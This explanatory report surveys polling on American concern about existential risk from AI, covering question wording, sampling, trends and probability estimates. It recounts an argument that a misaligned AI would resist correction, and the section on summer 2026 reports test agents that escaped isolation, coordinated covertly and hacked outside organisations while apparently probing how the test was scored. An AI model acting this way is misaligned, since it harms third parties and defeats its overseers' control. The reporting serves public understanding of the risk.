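# Public concern about existential risk from AI: how widespread it is, how it varies by political view, and how large people think the risk is

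## What do surveys measure when they ask about existential risk from AI?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent and severe loss of humanity's future, such as lasting loss of control to machines. Samuel Butler raised the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited Butler the one time he discussed it, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Pollsters now ask the public about this risk, mostly in the United States, and those who worry about it range from socialists to populist conservatives.

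### The outcomes and the argument

Pollsters have asked about AI making humans extinct, a breakdown of civilisation and people losing control of AI systems, which are different outcomes. Extinction means every human dies. A breakdown of civilisation counts as existential only if people never recover from it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut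 down a model is enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively hand over control. Even an irreversible loss of control need not kill everyone, though it could leave humanity marginalized indefinitely.

Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, such as when a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a pathogen. Experts usually distinguish it from loss of control, but a respondent who tells a pollster that AI could end humanity may be thinking of either one, or of the plot of a film.

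The basic argument for the risk is that a very capable AI system could have aims its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it. Developers train AI systems against a mathematical objective rather than writing in their goals line by line, and that objective often captures only part of what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that developers optimise to predict the next word when they want accurate, helpful answers. In a weak system, somebody notices the mismatch and fixes it. If developers built a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental tasks, its aims could be slightly off in the same way. It would have a reason to resist correction, because almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and keeps its aims unchanged, and it might be clever enough to succeed. The argument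 depends on several disputable premises: that such systems will exist, that the mismatch will survive further training, and that people will give the systems real power before they find the fault. It does not require the system to be malicious or conscious.

### Why ask people who do not work on AI?

Here, a non-specialist is anyone who does not research or build AI. The term includes voters, politicians, clergy, most executives, and generalist forecasters, even though these forecasters know a lot about prediction.

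Public opinion is poor evidence of how large the risk is, because many respondents may be relying on the same headlines rather than investigating the question independently. There are other reasons to survey the public. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that public opinion will and should shape AI policy. Some measures against AI risks will work only if people understand and support them, and surveys let the people who will live with the results express their views. The review also warns against assuming that attitudes expressed in a survey will turn into behaviour.

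### Four kinds of question

Dreksler and colleagues catalogue hundreds of studies, and among them are examples of four formats that readers of polls constantly run together.

Some surveys ask how worried people are about an outcome, but not how likely they think it is. In 2023, the polling firm YouGov and the AI Policy Institute asked about a thousand registered American voters how concerned they were about AI causing human extinction. Other surveys ask people to describe likelihood in words. The polling firm Ipsos asked people in 31 countries how likely AI was to replace their current job within five years, with answers such as "somewhat likely" and "very likely", and the same scale works for extinction. Others ask for a number. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers to estimate the probability of various large-scale harms over the next decade or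 two. When the harm is an AI catastrophe, the answer is called a risk estimate, or informally a "p(doom)". Finally, some surveys ask whether people support a policy. Elsey and Moss asked Americans whether they would support a federal agency for AI modeled on the Food and Drug Administration.

Now take an invented respondent, Denise, a 54-year-old school secretary, and suppose a thousand people answer exactly as she does.

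| Question (invented wording) | Denise's answer | Headline an editor could write |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI could end the human race? | Very concerned | Public dreads AI extinction |
| How likely is it that AI will end the human race? | Unlikely | Public doubts AI will end humanity |
| What is the probability, from 0 to 100%? | 5% | Public puts odds at one in twenty |
| Should reducing this risk be a global priority? | Yes | Public demands action on AI extinction |

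All four headlines are true, and Denise has not contradicted herself. People would ordinarily call a 5% chance unlikely, but a 5% chance of losing roughly eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths. She probably insures her house against a fire that is much less likely. Her neighbour might also answer 5% but tick "not concerned", because he thinks nothing can be done or expects to be dead by then. So nobody can convert a concern figure into a probability, or a probability into a concern figure.

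Questions about concern are also ambiguously worded. Dreksler and colleagues point out that they usually don't specify whether respondents should rate how worried they are, given how likely they think the outcome is, or how worried they would be if it happened. Almost anyone would worry if they believed human extinction was under way, so the second reading should raise reported concern. The questions also tend not to specify whether people should answer for themselves or for society.

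None of the four question formats measures salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote or rank problems. A respondent can agree that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority and still vote based on grocery prices.

Some people answer survey questions without having a prior opinion. Ipsos regularly includes a made-up politician in its polls, and in 2022, 6% of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about the politician and another 6% "a fair amount". An "I don't know" option would let such people avoid giving an opinion, but only 11% of the questions in the AI opinion database that Dreksler and colleagues use offer one. This looks like a serious gap for a subject as remote as extinction from AI.

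### Who answers, and how exact is the result?

For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, typically a list of home addresses. They know each address's chance of selection, but not the chance that the person selected will agree to take part. For an opt-in sample, people volunteer through advertisements, sign-up pages or websites that pay small rewards. Opt-in polls are cheap and common. Of 112 AI opinion studies in the database, 18% used probability samples, 39% used other samples with some quota or adjustment, and 43% used online samples with neither. Most of these studies were academic papers, so commercial polling may differ.

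Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three probability panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks from government data, on topics such as smoking and employment. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Pew runs a probability panel itself, so it has a stake in the comparison, but it didn't produce the benchmarks. Nobody can run the same check on answers about existential risk from AI, because there is no official data on how many people fear AI.

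Part of the error in opt-in polls comes from people who answer anything to collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, included questions to catch them in a survey of 11,114 people. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such questions. Many bogus respondents say yes whatever the question. In this survey, 7% of the sample answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, most of which should have drawn few honest yeses, whereas in Pew Research Center's earlier comparison only 1% to 2% of probability panel members did anything similar. According to the appendix Pew published with the study, bogus answers distort estimates of rare attitudes the most. If an opt-in poll finds that 4% of people are certain AI will kill everyone, it is hard to know how many of them mean it.

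Pollsters correct some imbalances in their samples by weighting. If half of a sample has a university degree but only 40% of the population does, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2, so that graduates make up 40% of the weighted sample. Weighting cannot help if the graduates who join survey panels think differently about AI from the graduates who do not.

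The margin of error describes how far a result may stray through the luck of the draw alone. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 people and an even split, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1000) = 0.031, or about 3 points either way. If pollsters repeated the survey 100 times, they would expect about 95 of the results to be within 3 points of the true figure. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that weighting widens the margin somewhat. The formula also doesn't account for errors from bad wording or dishonest answers.

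Readers most easily misinterpret results for subgroups. A poll of 1,067 adults includes roughly 160 Hispanic adults, and a group that size has a margin of error of 8 points. The party gap, the difference in percentage points between supporters of two parties on one question, also has a large margin of error. If a poll of 1,000 includes 300 Democrats and 300 Republicans, the margin is nearly 6 points for each group and about 8 points for the gap between them. A single poll of that size in which the share worried about AI is 5 points higher among Democrats than Republicans is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference, though five such polls in a row would be much stronger evidence.

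Even this much precision is doubtful for opt-in samples, because the formula assumes random selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) lets its members state a precision figure for such a poll only if they explain the statistical model behind it (*Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026). At AAPOR's conference in May, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) quoted its older guidance, which called a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". Dutwin (2025), who heads a competing probability panel at the research organisation NORC, concedes that opt-in polls often match national benchmarks well but finds them less stable within demographic groups.

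### Sponsors and wording

AAPOR's disclosure rules also require pollsters to name whoever commissioned and paid for a survey and to publish the exact wording, including any text before a question that might sway the answer. This matters for AI because some polls on extinction come from groups that campaign on the issue. Dreksler and colleagues note that one such group, the Campaign for AI Safety, gave little information about its methods or sample. An AI company that commissioned a poll would have the opposite interest. The evidence that funding biases results comes mainly from medicine, where industry-funded studies more often reach pro-industry conclusions, and it would be unfair to assume the same of every advocacy poll. A sponsor can also influence results without being dishonest, by choosing the topic or by not publishing a dull finding.

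When pollsters publish their wording, readers can check whether the survey gave respondents information or arguments that could influence their answers. In two of the 2023 surveys by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, respondents read an argument for and an argument against each policy before giving an opinion. This is a legitimate design, but it measures what people think after reading both arguments, and if one was more persuasive, the results lean toward that side.

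### Party, ideology and past vote

Pollsters commonly classify Americans politically in three ways, which sort people differently. To measure party identification, they ask whether people think of themselves as Democrats, Republicans or independents, and often ask independents which party they lean towards. To measure ideology, they offer a scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". The third measure is past vote, meaning whom people voted for in the last presidential election.

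Within one survey, the gap in concern between Democrats and Republicans can differ in size from the gap between liberals and conservatives, and neither is more correct. For example, an electrician might call himself a Democrat because his family always has, describe himself as conservative, and have voted for Donald Trump in 2024. If he is afraid of AI, his fear counts as Democratic, conservative or pro-Trump depending on which question the pollster used. People also change their party identification. If Republicans who fear AI start calling themselves independents, concern among Republicans falls without anyone having changed their mind about AI.

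Past vote is firmer in that respect because it refers to a single event and pollsters can compare the totals with official counts. But it leaves out people who didn't vote, and even good panels seem to include too few of them. All three probability panels in Pew's 2023 comparison overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which Pew links to having too many civically engaged members. Mercer found that bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner, who in his survey was Trump. So some of the "Trump voters" in an opt-in poll may be people who tick boxes for a reward, and their answers about AI are averaged in with the rest.

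## How many Americans think AI could threaten humanity?

In polls from September and October 2026, the share of Americans who saw AI as a danger to humanity's survival ranged from a third to nearly three quarters. The pollsters asked different questions, which probably explains much of the range, since opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks. The results are closer to one another than the headline figures suggest.

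### The polls of autumn 2026

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey published on 30 September. In it, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% of American adults surveyed saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This included 17% who thought this outcome "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

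Reuters/Ipsos had a similar total in October, when 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future.

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos got a much lower figure in the same month. Asked to rate several possible consequences of the growth of AI, 33% of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The respondents belong to KnowledgePanel, Ipsos's probability panel, so this result should be less affected by bogus answers than an opt-in poll would be. More people saw a high risk of every other danger on the list, including AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), AI eliminating many jobs (65%), and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%).

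### Why the figures differ

Politico's 63% includes everyone who answered "moderate". Excluding them leaves 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll who saw a high risk. The two surveys may have found much the same opinions but used different cutoffs to report them.

News reports then described the result imprecisely. Politico's summary was that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day", but somebody who thinks the risk is tiny would presumably agree with that too. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, presented a rating of risk as a fear, but somebody who rates the risk as moderate hasn't said they are afraid of it.

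A "moderate" risk of extinction is also hard to interpret, because people judge the size of a risk partly by what they could lose. A 5% chance is low for rain but not for a plane crash. Denise, the invented school secretary who put the chance of extinction at 5%, could reasonably answer "moderate" or "significant".

Quinnipiac's 73% is harder to compare with other polls. The closest comparison is from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked since 2023 how concerned people are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens conducted between 31 March and 2 April, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The total of 45% is 28 points below Quinnipiac's.

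Some of this gap comes from the answer options. YouGov offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's, so a gap of 20 points remains unexplained.

The method of contact probably doesn't explain the gap between Quinnipiac's and YouGov's figures. Quinnipiac's live interviewers called landlines and cell phones for its July survey of voters (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), while YouGov uses an opt-in online panel. People may adjust their answers when they talk to a stranger, although it isn't obvious which answer about AI would please the caller. Bogus yes answers in the opt-in panel would raise YouGov's figure, which makes the gap more puzzling.

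The difference between the two results could still come from the wording or the date. Anyone who thinks the danger is even slightly possible can agree that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. YouGov's question describes a narrower and more final event. The results were also nearly six months apart, and in that time the public learned that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Wording seems to be the larger cause, because Quinnipiac also asked about everyday harm from AI in both March and September, and those answers hardly changed.

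In a separate YouGov survey in March 2026, 41% of respondents were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Because AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the 45% for AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the word "AI" may also bring to mind a specific danger that "technology" does not.

"Concerned" is also a fairly mild word. In its spring survey, YouGov let people choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI. 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared".

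### Does "concerned" mean "thinks it likely"?

The main objection to questions about concern is that they mix how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. If many respondents are like Denise, who was very concerned about extinction but thought it unlikely, the share of people who report concern is a poor guide to how many expect a catastrophe.

A good many Americans, perhaps one in six, seem to worry about extinction from AI without thinking it likely. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of them thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Two months earlier, 45% of the adult citizens YouGov polled were concerned about it. Registered voters and adult citizens aren't the same population, but they overlap heavily.

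An older survey gives less reason to distinguish concern from perceived likelihood. In 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. That is almost the same as the 46% who were concerned about this possibility that April.

But the answers about other threats make the 44% hard to take literally. A quarter of respondents also thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Some may believe this, but others probably meant only that they could imagine it happening, or were clicking through the survey for the reward. AI ranked near the bottom of the nine threats, well behind nuclear weapons at 70% and world war at 67%. The order changed somewhat when YouGov ranked the threats by concern instead of likelihood, which suggests that people distinguished between the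 two questions.

Answers also depend on whether the question sets a time limit. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in November 2025, 53% said that AI will destroy humanity someday. It is surprising that over half agreed, since "will" is a stronger claim than Politico's "could". However, "someday" sets no deadline, so people who expect this only in the distant future can agree without being worried. The share of people who expect extinction therefore depends on wording about as much as the share who are concerned, and asking about likelihood doesn't solve this problem by itself.

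In the 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who told YouGov they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents, according to the trade site MarketingProfs.

Learning more about AI may make people fear it more, or people who take AI seriously may be more likely both to use it and to worry about it. Careless respondents could also account for part of the link between using AI and worrying about it. Someone who agrees with every question will claim to use AI constantly, know a great deal about it and be worried, and a few dozen such people among a thousand could produce part of the pattern. Regular users aren't gloomy about AI in general. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 51% of people who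 used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27% a negative one.

### Has concern grown since 2023?

Because wording matters so much, only repeated questions can show a trend. The most useful one on extinction is YouGov's question about the end of the human race. The April 2023 figure appears in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good.

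| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

Each survey had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error near 4 points, so a difference between two surveys has a margin of 5 to 6 points. The 10-point fall by late 2024 and the later 9-point recovery are therefore probably real. The rise from 43% to 45% could easily be chance, and so could the difference between April 2023 and April 2026. Overall, concern about extinction was about the same at the end of those three years as at the start.

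It isn't clear why concern dipped. A plausible explanation is that extinction was in the news more at the time of the first reading than in late 2024. A few weeks before that reading, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But five readings are too few to test this explanation, and the first two are more than a year and a half apart.

The recovery was part of a broader shift toward negative views of AI. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. But workers' concern about their own jobs hardly changed. In July 2023, 35% of employed respondents were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay, compared with 36% in spring 2026.

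Pew Research Center has a longer series, from a probability panel, on the much broader question of whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the start of August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). It then stayed within two points of that level every year and was 52% again on 22–28 June 2026.

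OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the one large jump in Pew's series coincides with the months when most Americans first heard of chatbots. Concern about extinction may have jumped at the same time, but YouGov's series starts too late to show whether it did.

Neither series shows the public growing steadily more alarmed as AI systems improved. The same share of Americans was more concerned than excited in June 2026 as in summer 2023, even though AI systems had become far more capable. Although the overall share was unchanged, Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that concern rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans.

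### Did the events of summer 2026 change opinion?

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of the month, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations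 during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

These agents pursued a goal in a way their developers did not intend, and got past barriers meant to contain them. That is closer to what the basic argument for the risk describes than most earlier news about AI was. The agents did not try to take over anything larger, and nobody has reported that they hurt anyone.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for coordination on the speed of AI development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed. Public First began its survey for Politico the next day. Some of the best-known people in the industry had just said that AI was moving too fast, so the poll may have measured concern at a peak.

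Quinnipiac asked adults both before and after these events whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of the 1,397 adults polled in mid-March said more harm, up 11 points since April 2025. In the Quinnipiac poll released at the end of September, 53% said so. Opinion on this question worsened in the year before the incidents and did not worsen further after them.

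This is good evidence against widespread alarm about AI in general, but weaker evidence about fear of extinction, since a person can be frightened by rogue AI agents and still expect AI to help with shopping and taxes.

YouGov asked about extinction again in September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about three in ten adults and concern didn't change in any other group, the rise among liberals adds nearly 6 points to the national figure.

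The summer's incidents may not explain this, because concern among liberal Democrats on Pew's broader question had already risen by 18 points between 2023 and June 2026, before any of the incidents became public. Liberals may have become more worried about extinction in the same period, for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face. In Pew's data, a fall in concern among conservative Republicans offset much of the rise, whereas in YouGov's data, conservatives' concern about extinction held steady.

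The clearest sign of a quick change is the headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), an article on a survey for The Economist on 18–21 September. But the headline refers to how serious people think the risks of AI are, including unemployment and fraud as well as the end of humanity.

The events of the summer may have raised concern about extinction by a few points, mainly on the left. There is no good evidence that it leapt from 45%, YouGov's spring figure, to 73%, Quinnipiac's autumn figure. Polls on how likely people think extinction is are also not directly comparable, because they used different questions and populations. In June, 27% of voters called extinction likely, and in October, 33% of adults saw a high risk of it.

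### Misuse or AI acting on its own?

People worry about different ways AI could threaten humanity. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion.

This result is striking because the news that summer was about autonomous agents. One reason may be that misuse is easier to imagine. People have met dishonest people and read about terrorists, and they can picture them using a powerful new tool without a theory of how machines acquire aims. The question also includes many kinds of harm by humans, such as a dictator using AI to spy on his citizens, a swindler using it to clone voices, or a company using it to manipulate its customers.

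Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two dangers, so people who fear autonomous AI but fear terrorists more count only toward the 52%, not the 33%. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about both dangers on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. The order is the same as in Quinnipiac's poll.

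YouGov's spring survey asked about a long list of possible results of AI, and 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race. Far more were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making (57%) and the creation of harmful weapons (44%). Losing oversight is related to losing control of AI, but many respondents may have been thinking of a bank that lets software refuse loans rather than a system that nobody can switch off.

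Given the preference for blaming people, some of the 73% may have been picturing a person using AI as a weapon rather than a system that nobody can stop. Neither the Politico question nor the ABC one separates the two dangers, so their totals also combine people who fear AI itself with people who fear how others will use it.

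## What probability do non-specialists give?

Groups of non-specialists have put existential risk from AI at from 1 in 30 million to about 50%. Some of this range reflects real differences between groups, but much of it comes from how researchers worded the question and what kind of number they asked for. The best single figure for the public is probably a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, though it too is shaky.

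An estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which event it covers and by what deadline. Forecasting surveys often include questions about a "catastrophe", usually defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for harm on about that scale that is not existential because humanity can eventually recover. A person's estimate for an AI catastrophe should therefore be higher than their estimate for extinction.

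### The general public

The most recent estimates from the public come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Superforecasters are generalists with a tested record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The public gave 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

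This event is far from existential, since many airliner crashes have killed more than 50 people. The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, but it highlights the experts' answers to that question. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses so fast that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

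It is hard to find a poll from 2025 or 2026 that asked a cross-section of the public for a numerical probability of extinction from AI. Pollsters have mostly asked how concerned people are, or had them describe the likelihood in words. The best available figure comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that the same institute published in 2023. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

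College graduates aren't typical of the public, and this sample answered before most of the events that have put AI in the news. But a median of 2% is consistent with the June 2026 poll in which 27% of American voters called extinction from AI likely. The median means that half the sample answered 2% or less, so the most worried quarter could have answered 60% without changing it.

### Percentages or odds

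The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, asking them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" rather than give a percentage. To help, it gave them ten examples of odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for odds |
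|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million means fewer than 300. Depending on which estimate it believed, a government would treat AI as an emergency or as a smaller concern than household accidents.

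Neither number clearly reflects what people believe. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely has to put a number on that thought, and each format suggests a different one. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, which rarely go below 1% or 2%. They see odds in lotteries, and "one in a million" is a common phrase for something that won't happen. Denise, the invented school secretary who answered 5%, might well write "1 in 1,000,000" if asked for odds a month later, without feeling she had changed her mind.

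The examples may matter as much as the format. People who have just read the probabilities for lightning and for a newborn becoming president may choose a similarly small number. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed a test to separate the two effects. Researchers would give some people percentages with low-probability examples (0.0003% for lightning) and others odds with ordinary examples (1 in 6 for a roll of a die). If the examples have the larger effect, the people who saw percentages would now give the lower estimates.

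It is also unclear how much the same effect influences specialists. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, replied that the size of the shift had surprised the team. He expected a smaller shift among experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. This seems right, but the effect could be a thousand times weaker for these groups and still change an estimate by a factor of 600.

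### Superforecasters and business leaders

From June to October 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. It paid those who succeeded. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. For an AI catastrophe by the same date, Hadshar and the institute give 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

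Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has a record on extinction, so their skill may not make their estimates of this risk more trustworthy than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known and found that the superforecasters had done badly on AI. They had given only a 2.3% chance to AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the experts had given it only 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

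People who underestimate how fast AI improves could easily underestimate how dangerous it will become. But the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the participants with the best short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest. The only evidence for the superforecasters' lower estimates is that the participants who best predicted what others would say tended to give lower risks, and this may only show that they understood the other participants.

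The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the tournament report as quoted in the discussion of the announcement. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been the ones most willing to take strange ideas seriously.

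A sample of educated members of the public did much worse than either group on the 38 questions. The average member scored at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. If people are this inaccurate about events within two years, their estimates for 2100 deserve little weight as forecasts, though they are still evidence of what people think.

In the 2026 panel, the superforecasters gave the highest estimate for the smaller AI disaster, twice the public's. For extinction, they gave the lowest of the percentage estimates, about a fifth of the college graduates'. The superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of about 180 from the smaller disaster to extinction, while the public's fell by a factor of 18. This comparison is rough because the samples, years and deadlines differ. Still, ordinary respondents seem to lower their estimates too little as the event gets more extreme, as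 one would expect if 1% or 2% is the smallest number that occurs to them.

At a Yale University summit in 2023, chief executives suggested that AI could potentially destroy humanity in five to ten years, according to The Washington Stand's *Americans' Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026). This much-repeated claim doesn't include a probability, and "could potentially" is compatible with both a 60% chance and a 0.1% chance. The summit also took place only months after ChatGPT's release, so it is a poor guide to what executives think now.

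### The audience at Harvard

The highest estimates come from people who attended a talk about the danger. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, including that AI models trained on human writing may be better able to understand what people want than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

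*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that audience members answered before the event and again afterwards. One of the authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness the study measures. About 180 people attended. 129 completed the survey before the event and 113 afterwards, and the authors could match the responses of 89 people who did both.

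The main question was how likely people thought it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It had no deadline and included an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, each with a description: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60% ("roughly a coin flip"), 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. The mean was calculated by counting each answer as the midpoint of its range.

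| 89 matched participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share who put the risk at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Share very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the argument, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but two people are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

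Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the argument did not give noticeably higher estimates than people who had heard little. If each exposure raised estimates permanently, the well-informed should have started higher. Perhaps the effect of a talk wears off, or perhaps newcomers who choose to attend one are already unusually worried. Kestin and Soares did their only follow-up survey right after people had listened to a persuasive speaker, so nobody knows whether the newcomers still gave higher estimates a month later. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer.

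A mean near 50% is very weak evidence about the public because the audience was self-selected. Its answers on policy also show how unusual it was. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey with the same wording. Only four of the 89 people at the talk were Harvard undergraduates, while 13 were retired and 45 worked outside academia.

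The condition in the question also affects the answer. Someone who is confident that governments will step in could put the risk at 50% if companies proceed unimpeded but at 5% overall.

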